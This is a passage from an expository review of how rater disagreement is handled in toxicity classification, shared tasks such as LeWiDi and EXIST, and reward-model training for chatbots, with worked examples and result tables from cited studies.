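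In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether raters' demographic groups help predict their individual toxicity ratings. They started with Davani and colleagues' per-rater model and added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to groups at random. For women, the macro-F1 scores were 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

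Gordon and colleagues found that information about raters' groups helped, but they compared their model with one that had no information about the rater. They didn't test a model with rater IDs but no groups. Orlikowski and colleagues made that comparison with a different design, and found that groups add little once the model has a person's own ratings. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they rest on different comparisons. However, Orlikowski and colleagues used one attribute at a time, and they studied general toxicity instead of comments about the raters' own groups, where they would expect a larger effect.

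Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, addressed the first of these limits. They trained the language model Llama 3 on five rating tasks, including offensiveness and chatbot safety, and described each rater by age, gender, race and education together. For raters the model had seen in training, the descriptions improved predictions a little, and ID numbers improved them much more. Combining the two did no better than using the ID alone. For new raters, the descriptions barely improved predictions.

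The small improvement for familiar raters came almost entirely from people whose combination of attributes was unique. In one dataset, only one rater was a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, so this description identified him. Sixteen raters were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, and for common profiles like theirs the descriptions brought no consistent gain. Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have more distinctive experiences that affect their ratings. All the raters lived in the US, so differences between countries could be larger.

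These findings are a bigger problem for systems that invent a rater from a demographic profile than for jury learning, where each juror is a real person whose ratings the model has learned from. But a practitioner who gives six jury seats to women still doesn't know which standards those women apply. To represent people who count contempt as hateful, it would be more direct to choose jurors by how they have rated contemptuous comments. Gordon and colleagues suggest finding groups of this kind automatically as future work.

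### Votes that nobody cast

Even if the model predicts a rater's vote correctly, the rater hasn't voted. The people in Kumar and colleagues' dataset gave their ratings before jury learning existed, so they can't have agreed to serve on its juries. They can't decline a case, and they will never learn what votes the model predicted for them. If a rater has changed her mind about headscarf jokes since 2021, her predicted vote stays the same.

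How much this objection matters depends on what the jury is for. If its verdict is evidence of what members of a religion think, the predictions have to be accurate, but the members don't need to consent to each one, just as poll respondents don't need to consent to each use of a poll. The objection is much stronger if the verdict is supposed to bind a platform because the jurors have authority. Coyne requires a random or representative group for that authority, and a practitioner who chooses the jury's composition by hand provides neither, although Coyne might allow a minority extra weight.

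Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that predicted jurors can't deliberate. If a real jury were judging a joke about a religion, a member of that religion might explain that men who pull off women's headscarves in the street repeat the joke, and some of the other jurors might then change their votes. Schaekermann and colleagues found that crowd workers became more accurate when they discussed disagreements, but they also saw dominant members steer some expert panels. A predicted jury avoids that pressure, but its votes can't reflect what jurors would have learned from each other.

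People may not regard a jury as the most legitimate judge. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), participants considered contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. They rated expert panels as the most legitimate and were wary of judgment by their peers. People can be wrong about which process deserves their trust, but the finding is still awkward for jury learning, which borrows the name of the jury to justify its results.

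Predictions could also replace the people they describe. A company with a model of 80 non-binary raters might see no need to hire more. Fleisig and colleagues warn against this tokenism and say that predicted ratings should help collect data from a wider range of people, not substitute for such data.

### Whoever allots the seats decides

In the headscarf example, a practitioner who wants the comment removed can give the religion's members seven seats, and one who wants to keep it can give them five. Either could call their jury balanced. Gordon and colleagues imagine a site owner who tries out different juries, watches how the verdicts change and begins with one that she thinks represents her community. An owner could also use this procedure to find a jury that approves of what she already wanted to do.

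Gordon and colleagues concede that a practitioner could leave out a relevant group, and that a jury of racists produces a racist classifier. They expect people who choose openly to choose more diverse juries, and the moderators in their study did. But all 18 moderators were under 35 and had volunteered for a study that explained how a jury differs from a majority vote, so other practitioners might choose differently. A platform could also blame the jury for an unpopular decision, which is why Gordon and colleagues insist that the platform remains responsible for what its classifier does.

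The best reply to this objection is that a majority vote also allots seats, but implicitly. Suppose members of the religion make up 5% of a project's rater pool. A randomly chosen panel of five will include none of them 77% of the time, and a majority will call the headscarf comment hateful about 2% of the time. Members of the religion have so little influence because of who signed up for the work, and nobody at the project may have chosen that outcome. The 74% White share in Kumar and colleagues' data allots seats in the same way.

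The reply refutes the idea that a vote is neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular jury is fair. An accidental composition has the advantage that nobody picked it for the verdicts it would produce. A platform that uses jury learning can gain the same protection by fixing the jury's composition before it sees any results. Gordon and colleagues also propose opening the interface to the public, publishing the composition and letting affected people object to it, much as lawyers in the US can challenge the removal of a juror. If a verdict still depends on a single seat, the platform can consult real members of the targeted group before it acts.

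## Shared tasks and scoring when raters disagree

Developers have to score a soft-label model or a predicted jury on new items to learn whether it represents people better than a majority vote. The usual test set has one majority label per item, so a model scores higher by ignoring minorities. In the two-standards pool, 20% of comments are contested and every comment has many ratings. A model that always gives A's answer scores 100%, though B's supporters reject its answer on every contested comment. A model that gave B's answer on 30% of the contested comments, in proportion to B's support, would score 94%.

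*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argued that researchers who train models on disagreement should also account for it when testing those models. They can have the model give one answer per item and compare it with each rater's, or have it predict the ratings themselves.

### Rescoring a classifier against individual raters

A platform has to make one decision about each comment. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ask how many people would agree with that decision. Comparing it with every raw rating would overstate disagreement, because some ratings are slips. So they estimate each rater's primary label, the one she would choose most often if she judged the same comment attentively many times without remembering her earlier answers.

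The estimate relies on raters who judged the same item twice. If a rating departs from the rater's primary label with probability p, her two ratings differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In the two-standards pool, everyone contradicts themselves 18% of the time, so p is 0.1, the true rate of slips. With two categories, the share of raters whose primary label is "hateful" is then

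(observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

On a contested comment, this correction turns the observed 66% into (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 70%, the exact share of A raters. On a plain threat, it turns 90% into 100%. It removes the distortion that slips cause in a soft label, but a rater's consistent misreading still counts as a primary label.

Gordon and colleagues' main dataset, Jigsaw, has 1.8 million comments rated for toxicity and about 100,000 repeat ratings. Gordon and colleagues pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement and estimated p for each level. Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes p about 0.18. The correction changes a six-to-four vote to a split of roughly two to one.

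They then scored an "oracle", an imaginary model that always gives the majority label and so gets 100% on an ordinary test.

| Task | Oracle's accuracy against raw ratings | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which meaning a word has | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| What a photo shows | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| How adult a web page is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |

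For toxicity, the paper uses ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier built to a popular design from a public competition fell from 0.973 to 0.726 after adjustment. The drop the paper highlights, from 0.95 to 0.73, compares a published model's ordinary score with the oracle's adjusted score, so it doesn't describe any single model.

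These results are from 2021, but a better classifier wouldn't change the oracle's scores, which depend only on the ratings. For toxicity, only 49% of the stable "toxic" judgments were on comments the oracle flagged, and the rest were on comments that most raters considered harmless. Gordon and colleagues treat the oracle's ROC AUC of 0.734 as the highest any classifier could reach. That is true only of classifiers that answer yes or no, since a model that ranked comments by the share of raters who found them toxic could score higher.

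The adjustment is also approximate. For datasets without repeat ratings, Gordon and colleagues estimate p from how well a recommender-style model fits each rater's answers. On Jigsaw, that method gives the oracle a score of 0.806 instead of 0.734. They also checked 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, treating that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The adjustment brought measured accuracy only 27% closer to the accuracy against those labels.

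Even a perfect adjustment would still reward models for following the majority. If 70% of raters call a comment "hateful" and 30% call it "not hateful", the best-scoring model will never answer "not hateful". Gordon and colleagues concede this, but point out that the lower score at least forces developers to see how many people their model overrules.

### Three editions of LeWiDi

The LeWiDi ("Learning with Disagreements") competitions are shared tasks in which teams train models to predict the disagreement between raters. The organizers publish training data, hold back the test ratings and score every team's predictions the same way. Leonardelli and colleagues, who ran the 2025 edition, describe how the series changed.

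| Edition | Data | Scoring | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Six datasets of text and images, all in English; humour was the only subjective task | Cross-entropy | Over 100 teams downloaded the data, but few competed |
| 2023 | Text only: misogyny, hate speech and offensiveness, in English and Arabic | Cross-entropy and F1 | Over 130 groups registered, 30 submitted predictions |
| 2025 | Text only: irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference | Distances and error rates | 53 people registered, 15 teams submitted predictions |

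The 2023 edition came closest to value disagreement, but it didn't ask teams to predict individual raters' answers. The 2025 edition added that task and datasets in which raters answer on a scale.

| 2025 dataset | What raters judged | Answers | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply on Twitter or Reddit is ironic, in nine languages | Yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a response is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
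| Paraphrase | Whether two questions ask the same thing | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether a statement follows from a passage | One or more of three labels | 500 | 4 |

In Task A, a system predicts the soft label. In Task B, it receives a particular rater's ID and predicts what that person said.

### How the scores work

For irony and inference, Task A uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. If a model predicts 90% "hateful" and 10% "not hateful" for the comment about religious teachers, which split its raters three to two, the distance is

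|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6

A perfect prediction scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2.

For answers on a scale, Task A uses the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far apart the answers are. In one item from the sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and gets the response "hi". Four raters scored its sarcasm 1, 1, 2 and 3. If a model predicts that everyone will choose 4, half of its prediction has to move three points, a quarter two points and a quarter one point:

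0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25

A prediction that everyone will choose 6 is worse, at 4.25. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

For irony and inference, Task B uses the error rate. If the model predicts that all five raters will call the comment about religious teachers hateful and two do not, the error rate is 0.4. For scales, the organizers divide the gap between the predicted and actual answers by the difference between the scale's highest and lowest points. Predicting 4 for a rater who chose 1 on the six-point sarcasm scale gives an error of 3/5, or 0.6.

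A model can do perfectly on Task A and badly on Task B. Suppose three of five raters label an item "hateful" and two do not. If the model predicts "hateful" for both dissenters and only one of the majority, it gets the three-to-two split right, so the Manhattan distance is 0, but it gets four of the five raters wrong.

### Why the organizers dropped cross-entropy

Leonardelli and colleagues abandoned cross-entropy because Rizzi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively. Its formula can give a perfect prediction a higher penalty than an imperfect one. For example, a model that exactly predicts a 60/40 split between raters gets a penalty of 0.67, while a model that gives only 60% to an answer every rater chose gets 0.51. Manhattan distance ranks the two predictions correctly, with distances of 0 and 0.8.

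The Manhattan distance has a flaw of its own when each item has few ratings: it can reward a model for predicting that a small minority doesn't exist. Suppose 10% of a population would call a reply ironic, and five randomly chosen people rate it. There is a 59% chance that none of them will call it ironic, so a prediction of 0% is closer to the raters' shares on average (a distance of 0.20) than the correct prediction of 10% (0.24). Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, since its average is lowest at the true 10%. Squaring the gaps before adding them would also make the true share the best prediction, and a perfect match would still score 0.

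### Results of the 2025 edition

Opt-ICL, a system that Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe, ranked first overall in both tasks. It uses Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model from Google, and works in four steps:

1. Sorensen and Choi train the model on more than 40 other datasets, many of which record how people's answers vary.
2. They train it further on each competition dataset, grouping the examples by rater.
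3. To predict a rating, they give the model the rater's demographics, a sample of that rater's past answers and the new item. About 16 past answers fit for irony, and about 30 for the other datasets.
4. The model gives a probability for each possible answer. Task B uses the best single answer, and Task A combines the predictions for everyone who rated the item.

In the results below, lower is better. The baseline always predicts the most frequent answer in the training data or, in Task A, the most frequent soft label.

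| Dataset | Task A: Opt-ICL | Best other team | Baseline | Task B: Opt-ICL | Best other team | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.428 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.792 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 1.200 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

With two categories, the Manhattan distance is twice the error in either share. On irony, Opt-ICL's predicted share of raters who saw irony was therefore off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some of that error arises because each reply has only about five ratings. If 30% of a population would call a reply ironic, a model that predicted exactly 30% would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 from the shares among five random raters.

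The gain in predicting individuals was smaller. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of the irony ratings wrong, about a twelfth fewer than the baseline's 31.6%. No other team did significantly better than the baseline on this test. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of raters made the test difficult. On sarcasm, which had even more raters, Opt-ICL's predictions of a rater's answer were off by about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline.

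On the two datasets with four raters, the team twinhter did better than Opt-ICL in Task B. Twinhter trained the much smaller BERT, using a separate example for each pair of text and rater. Each of these test sets has only 50 items, so even large gaps can be due to chance. In Task A on the paraphrase dataset, the organizers found no significant difference between scores of 0.983, 1.120 and 1.200.

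### Past answers and demographics

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered. These are the Task B scores:

| Version of Opt-ICL | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| One past answer per rater | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |

Cutting the number of past answers to one made all four scores significantly worse. Leaving out demographics made a slight but significant difference on irony and no significant difference on the others. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics add little once a model has a person's own ratings.

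Some fine-tuned models did gain from rater demographics. The McMaster team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most, though its error rate of 0.311 on irony was still not significantly better than the baseline. Twinhter gained most from rater information on the datasets with few raters. With only four raters in the data, such details may simply have identified the rater.

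A rater's past answers can also help for reasons unrelated to the rater's standards. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second by showing OpenAI's GPT-4o ten past answers from each rater, without further training. They found that their models learned to copy a paraphrase rater who chose 0 far more often than the others, even for unrelated questions that the others scored below zero. Copying this improves the score, but it is a habit in using the scale and need not reflect a difference in opinion.

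The same models often predicted agreement where raters had split. In one exchange, someone recalled the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and another user replied, "How old are you?" More than half the raters called the reply ironic, but the models predicted that every rater would take it literally. Ignatev and colleagues suggest that such cases may make it impossible to align language models fully with a plurality of views. This suggestion goes well beyond the evidence, because ten past answers may have been too few to show how a rater recognizes irony.

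### Limits of the 2025 data

Every rater in the test data also appears in the training data, so the results don't show how well a system would predict the ratings of someone new. Leonardelli and colleagues consider this limitation likely to matter in practice. A platform using such a system would have to make predictions for most of its users without having seen their ratings.

The paraphrase and inference datasets have the same problem more severely, because the same four people rated every item. A system can score well by learning those four people's habits, and four raters can't represent the range of views in a population.

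On the inference data, systems also earn credit for predicting mistakes. LeWiDi uses Weber-Genzel and colleagues' labels from before the raters reviewed their own reasons, including labels the raters later withdrew.

Raters weren't asked a moral question in any of the four datasets. Two raters with the same values can disagree about whether "How old are you?" is ironic because they imagine different tones of voice. The 2025 results show that models can partly predict who will disagree, but not whether they can predict who counts contempt without a threat as hateful.

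### The EXIST tasks on sexism

The EXIST competitions, which began in 2021, cover sexism, where raters' values are more likely to matter. *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023) describes how the 2023 edition scored systems on disagreement as well as on a single label. By 2025 the data covered tweets, memes and TikTok videos (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, *Overview of EXIST 2025*, 2025). *EXIST 2026* (Plaza and Carrillo-De-Albornoz, 2025) announced that the sixth edition would add heart rate, eye movements and brain activity (EEG), recorded while people viewed potentially sexist material.

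The 2026 meme data consist of 3,984 training and 1,053 test memes in English and Spanish. Systems predict whether a meme is sexist, whether its author endorses or criticizes the sexism, and which of five kinds of sexism it contains, such as stereotyping or objectification. In the soft competition, systems predict the share of raters who chose each label, and in the hard competition they choose the labels themselves. Both competitions use ICM, a measure that compares the information in a system's output with that in the reference labels.

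In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) trained one small network on the share of raters who chose each label and entered it in both competitions. The table gives the rank of their best entry on each question.

| Question about the meme | Rank, soft scoring | Rank, hard scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Is it sexist? | 4th | 14th |
| Does the author endorse or criticize the sexism? | 4th | 12th |
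| Which kinds of sexism does it contain? | 1st | 8th |

The system did much better when it was scored on predicting how raters split. This may be partly because the team used an untuned cut-off of 0.5 to produce all its hard labels. Ranking first also doesn't mean the predictions were accurate. The winning entry's normalized score on the kinds of sexism was 0.35, lower than the 0.54 that the team's fourth-placed entry reached on whether a meme was sexist.

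Fasulo and colleagues also tested whether the EEG recordings could help and decided not to use them. In 15,477 viewing sessions, brain activity did not differ significantly between memes that most raters called sexist and the rest. Because the team grouped the recordings by majority label, the test couldn't show whether a viewer's brain activity matched that viewer's own opinion of the meme.

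## What a reward model learns from divided raters

A classifier can output a 66 to 34 split between raters and somebody else can make the decision, but a chatbot has to answer. A minority of raters can lose its influence when the developer trains the reward model, and again when the developer uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot.

### From votes to answers

Suppose the raters in the two-standards pool, split 70 to 30, compare many similar pairs of chatbot responses, and the larger group's standard favours response A each time. After slips, response A gets 66% of the votes. If the developer trains on every vote, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when it also gives A a 66% chance of winning, which requires a gap between the two scores of

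r_A − r_B = ln(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.66

When 66% of the raters' votes favor A, the reward gap is also about 0.66, by coincidence. If the developer first reduces the votes to five-rater majority labels, A wins 78% of the labels, and the gap grows to ln(0.78 / 0.22), or about 1.27. With 101 raters per pair, A would win over 99.9% of the labels and the gap would exceed 6.9, though the raters' opinions would be the same.

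In the next step, the developer trains the chatbot to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting chatbot. The training maximizes

average score − β × KL(trained chatbot, starting chatbot)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two chatbots' probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off comes from multiplying each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the starting chatbot was equally likely to give A and B, the odds of A after training are exp((r_A − r_B)/β) to 1.

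| β | Trained on every vote: odds of A | Share of B answers | Trained on majority labels: odds of A | Share of B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 34% | 3.5 to 1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 to 1 | 21% | 12.6 to 1 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 760 to 1 | 0.13% | 317,000 to 1 | 0.0003% |

With a strong penalty (β = 1), a chatbot trained on every vote reproduces the raters' split exactly. With a weak one (β = 0.1), training raises the odds of 1.94 to the tenth power, and the chatbot almost never answers B. Keeping every vote is therefore not enough to preserve the minority's answer, and a developer who does so with the weak penalty ends up with far fewer B answers than one who uses majority labels with the strong penalty.

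These odds apply to training that reaches the best trade-off, which real training may not do. They also depend on the starting chatbot. If it gave B ten times as often as A, the odds at β = 0.1 would be 76 to 1 instead of 760 to 1.

Reproducing the split doesn't serve the minority well either. If the chatbot's users are divided 70 to 30 like the raters, and it gives A at random 66% of the time, 56% of its answers match what the user prefers (0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34). A chatbot that always gave A would match 70%, so a developer with one chatbot for everyone has a good reason to favour A. The other 30% of users would be better served if the chatbot could find out which answer they want.

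### Preference learning as a Borda count

The calculation above involves only two responses. With more, the reward model may not even favour the response that most raters prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when "hidden context" affects raters' choices. Hidden context is anything that influences a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

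They proved that standard preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them. For a reward model, the equivalent is the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of the alternatives:

Borda count of a = average over all alternatives b of P(a preferred to b)

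The result follows from the way Bradley–Terry training settles. If every pair is compared equally often, training stops when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual ones. (The proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell their dying grandmother that they have left her religion. One response advises telling her, one weighs both sides, and one advises saying nothing. In this invented example, 60% of raters value honesty most and 40% value her peace of mind most. Each group's utilities (how good it finds each response) are as follows.

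| Response | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Weigh both sides | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

"Tell her" has the highest average utility and beats both alternatives by 60% to 40%. But "weigh both sides" wins the Borda count, because all the raters prefer it to saying nothing. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores it about 0.305 higher than "tell her", and so predicts that 58% of raters prefer it, when only 40% do. At β = 0.1, the chatbot would weigh both sides about 21 times as often as it advised telling her.

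Many people would welcome the compromise, but it wins only because "say nothing" was among the responses compared. Without that option, "tell her" would win with 60% of the votes. The reward model's ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer asked raters to compare.

Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretended that weighing both sides was the worst response, its Borda count would fall to 0.4 and "tell her" would win. To do this, raters would need to know how the others were likely to vote, and a paid rater who sees a few pairs at a time usually doesn't know that.

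The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the alternatives, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models are trained on a few responses per prompt and generalize from similar ones, so the Borda count describes their behaviour only approximately.

### Votes don't record how much is at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Trained on their votes, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which saves most users a little time and leaves poorer ones without information they need to afford college.

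Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but loses the vote by 80% to 20%. If the poorer users gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot would do better to leave the grant out, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank responses by average utility, however many comparisons it has.

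A reward model can still rank responses in the right order if, for example, the departures from a response's average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Slips could meet this condition if they were about equally common on all responses. Value disagreement is unlikely to meet it, because it is large on some responses and absent on others.

It isn't obvious that a developer should want average utility. The calculation treats 10 points for one person as equal to 10 points for another, and nobody can check from their choices whether they are equal. A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. This hurts the student who needs the grant, but it also gives no extra influence to a rater who badly wants members of a religion barred from teaching. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

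### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

Their remedy is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. One version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the scores as normally distributed. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed score levels. Neither needs the raters' IDs or any record of why they chose as they did.

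A single pair can't determine the spread. If 66% of raters prefer A, A's mean lead divided by the combined spread must be 0.41. A lead of 0.41 with a spread of 1 fits the vote, and so does a lead of 4.1 with a spread of 10. The reward model has to narrow down the spread from other comparisons, and because it still learns only from comparisons, the impossibility result also applies to its means.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on preference data from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Half the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful, and the other half recorded which was more harmless. They trained the reward model on both halves together without indicating which instruction applied to each comparison. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. For the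 mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower figure correctly indicated that the combined data contained two conflicting standards.

They also gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

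| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Correct on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

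The cautious versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, so a response that does very badly under either standard ranks low. Without this rule, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from using the predicted spread to rank responses, so a developer who ranked them by the average of the predicted distribution would have gained nothing here.

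The researchers used these reward models to score existing responses, but didn't train a chatbot with them. They also chose the hidden difference, which was between two sets of instructions and may be easier to detect than a difference between people who received the same instructions. Ranking by the 1st percentile gives any group with a strong objection something close to a veto. This is useful against harmful answers, but may not be enough for a minority that finds the chatbot's answers too cautious.

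### What raters disagree about

These examples involve serious disagreements, but ordinary preference data contain many milder ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found them in two collections of paired chatbot responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a preference slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers worked out preferences from the differences between scores.

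Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and judged what had caused each split. A split could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

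| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
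| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement is harmless. When the prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. When the prompt was "pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduced itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt. Values are more clearly involved in a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response listed some and the other said that none were acceptable.

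Safety refusals account for 16% of the divided pairs in MultiPref, or about 6% of all pairs. Adding the pairs in which one or both responses refuse would bring the figure to at most 16% of all pairs, and probably less because the categories overlap. In HelpSteer2, the closest thing to a value dispute is the choice between complying and refusing, which arises in about 1% of all pairs. The two datasets use different prompts, and MultiPref took some of its prompts from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers. The amount of moral disagreement in preference data therefore depends heavily on which prompts the developer chooses.

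A preference for short answers is also a standard, and two raters who read both responses the same way can still differ on it. In this broad sense, much disagreement over style is value disagreement too. It carries less moral weight, but a reward model treats it the same way, and a user who wants a 53-word answer can get the length most raters preferred instead, in every conversation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences and not raters' mistakes, based on small samples and their own reading of the pairs. Three of them labelled 50 additional pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately about the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, similar guesses by experts had no significant relation to raters' behaviour. Nobody asked the raters in Zhang and colleagues' datasets to judge the same pairs again,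 so we don't know how often they would still have disagreed.

### Whether the scores reveal a split

If a reward model gave similar scores to two responses that divided raters, a developer could at least find such pairs and treat them with care. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every rating, and tested them on 500 new pairs.

They conclude that reward models are about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. That is somewhat too strong for one model, which was trained on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, 0.86 where the majority saw a tie, and 1.22 on divided pairs, about halfway between the other two. But the average gap was 1.34 on pairs where raters felt strongly on both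 sides, so the model was more decisive where the disagreement was sharper.

A further test asked whether a small gap could identify the sharply divided pairs. The measure was ROC AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Bradley–Terry model trained on | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Every rating | 0.438 | 0.489 |

Both ways of training did slightly worse than guessing. Two larger reward models from 2024, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. (Zhang and colleagues did better with models that also predict the variance of the scores.)

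Training on every rating should produce smaller score gaps where raters split. One likely reason for its failure to do so is that each pair has only three to five ratings, and the model has to infer from the text alone which new pairs will divide people. A developer who sees only the scores also can't tell whether raters are indifferent or divided. The gap should be near zero both when every rater finds two responses equally good and when half strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B.

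Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters, with similar results. On MultiPref, with a commonly used judging prompt, the model named a winner on 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. When human raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the judge favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A chatbot can therefore lose points on a benchmark for refusing whenever a substantial minority would want it to.

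The original public release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 pairs because its creators had excluded those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues restored these pairs and published the individual ratings with the creators' help. Excluding divided pairs is defensible if the aim is a clean signal of general quality. However, a reward model trained on the remaining pairs still has to score responses on which people disagree, and its training data contains fewer examples of such disagreement.

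### Keeping every rating and toxicity

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the treatment of disagreement changes a chatbot's behaviour. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender. The raters saw one response at a time, used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed that it was toxic, and answered four other questions. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs.

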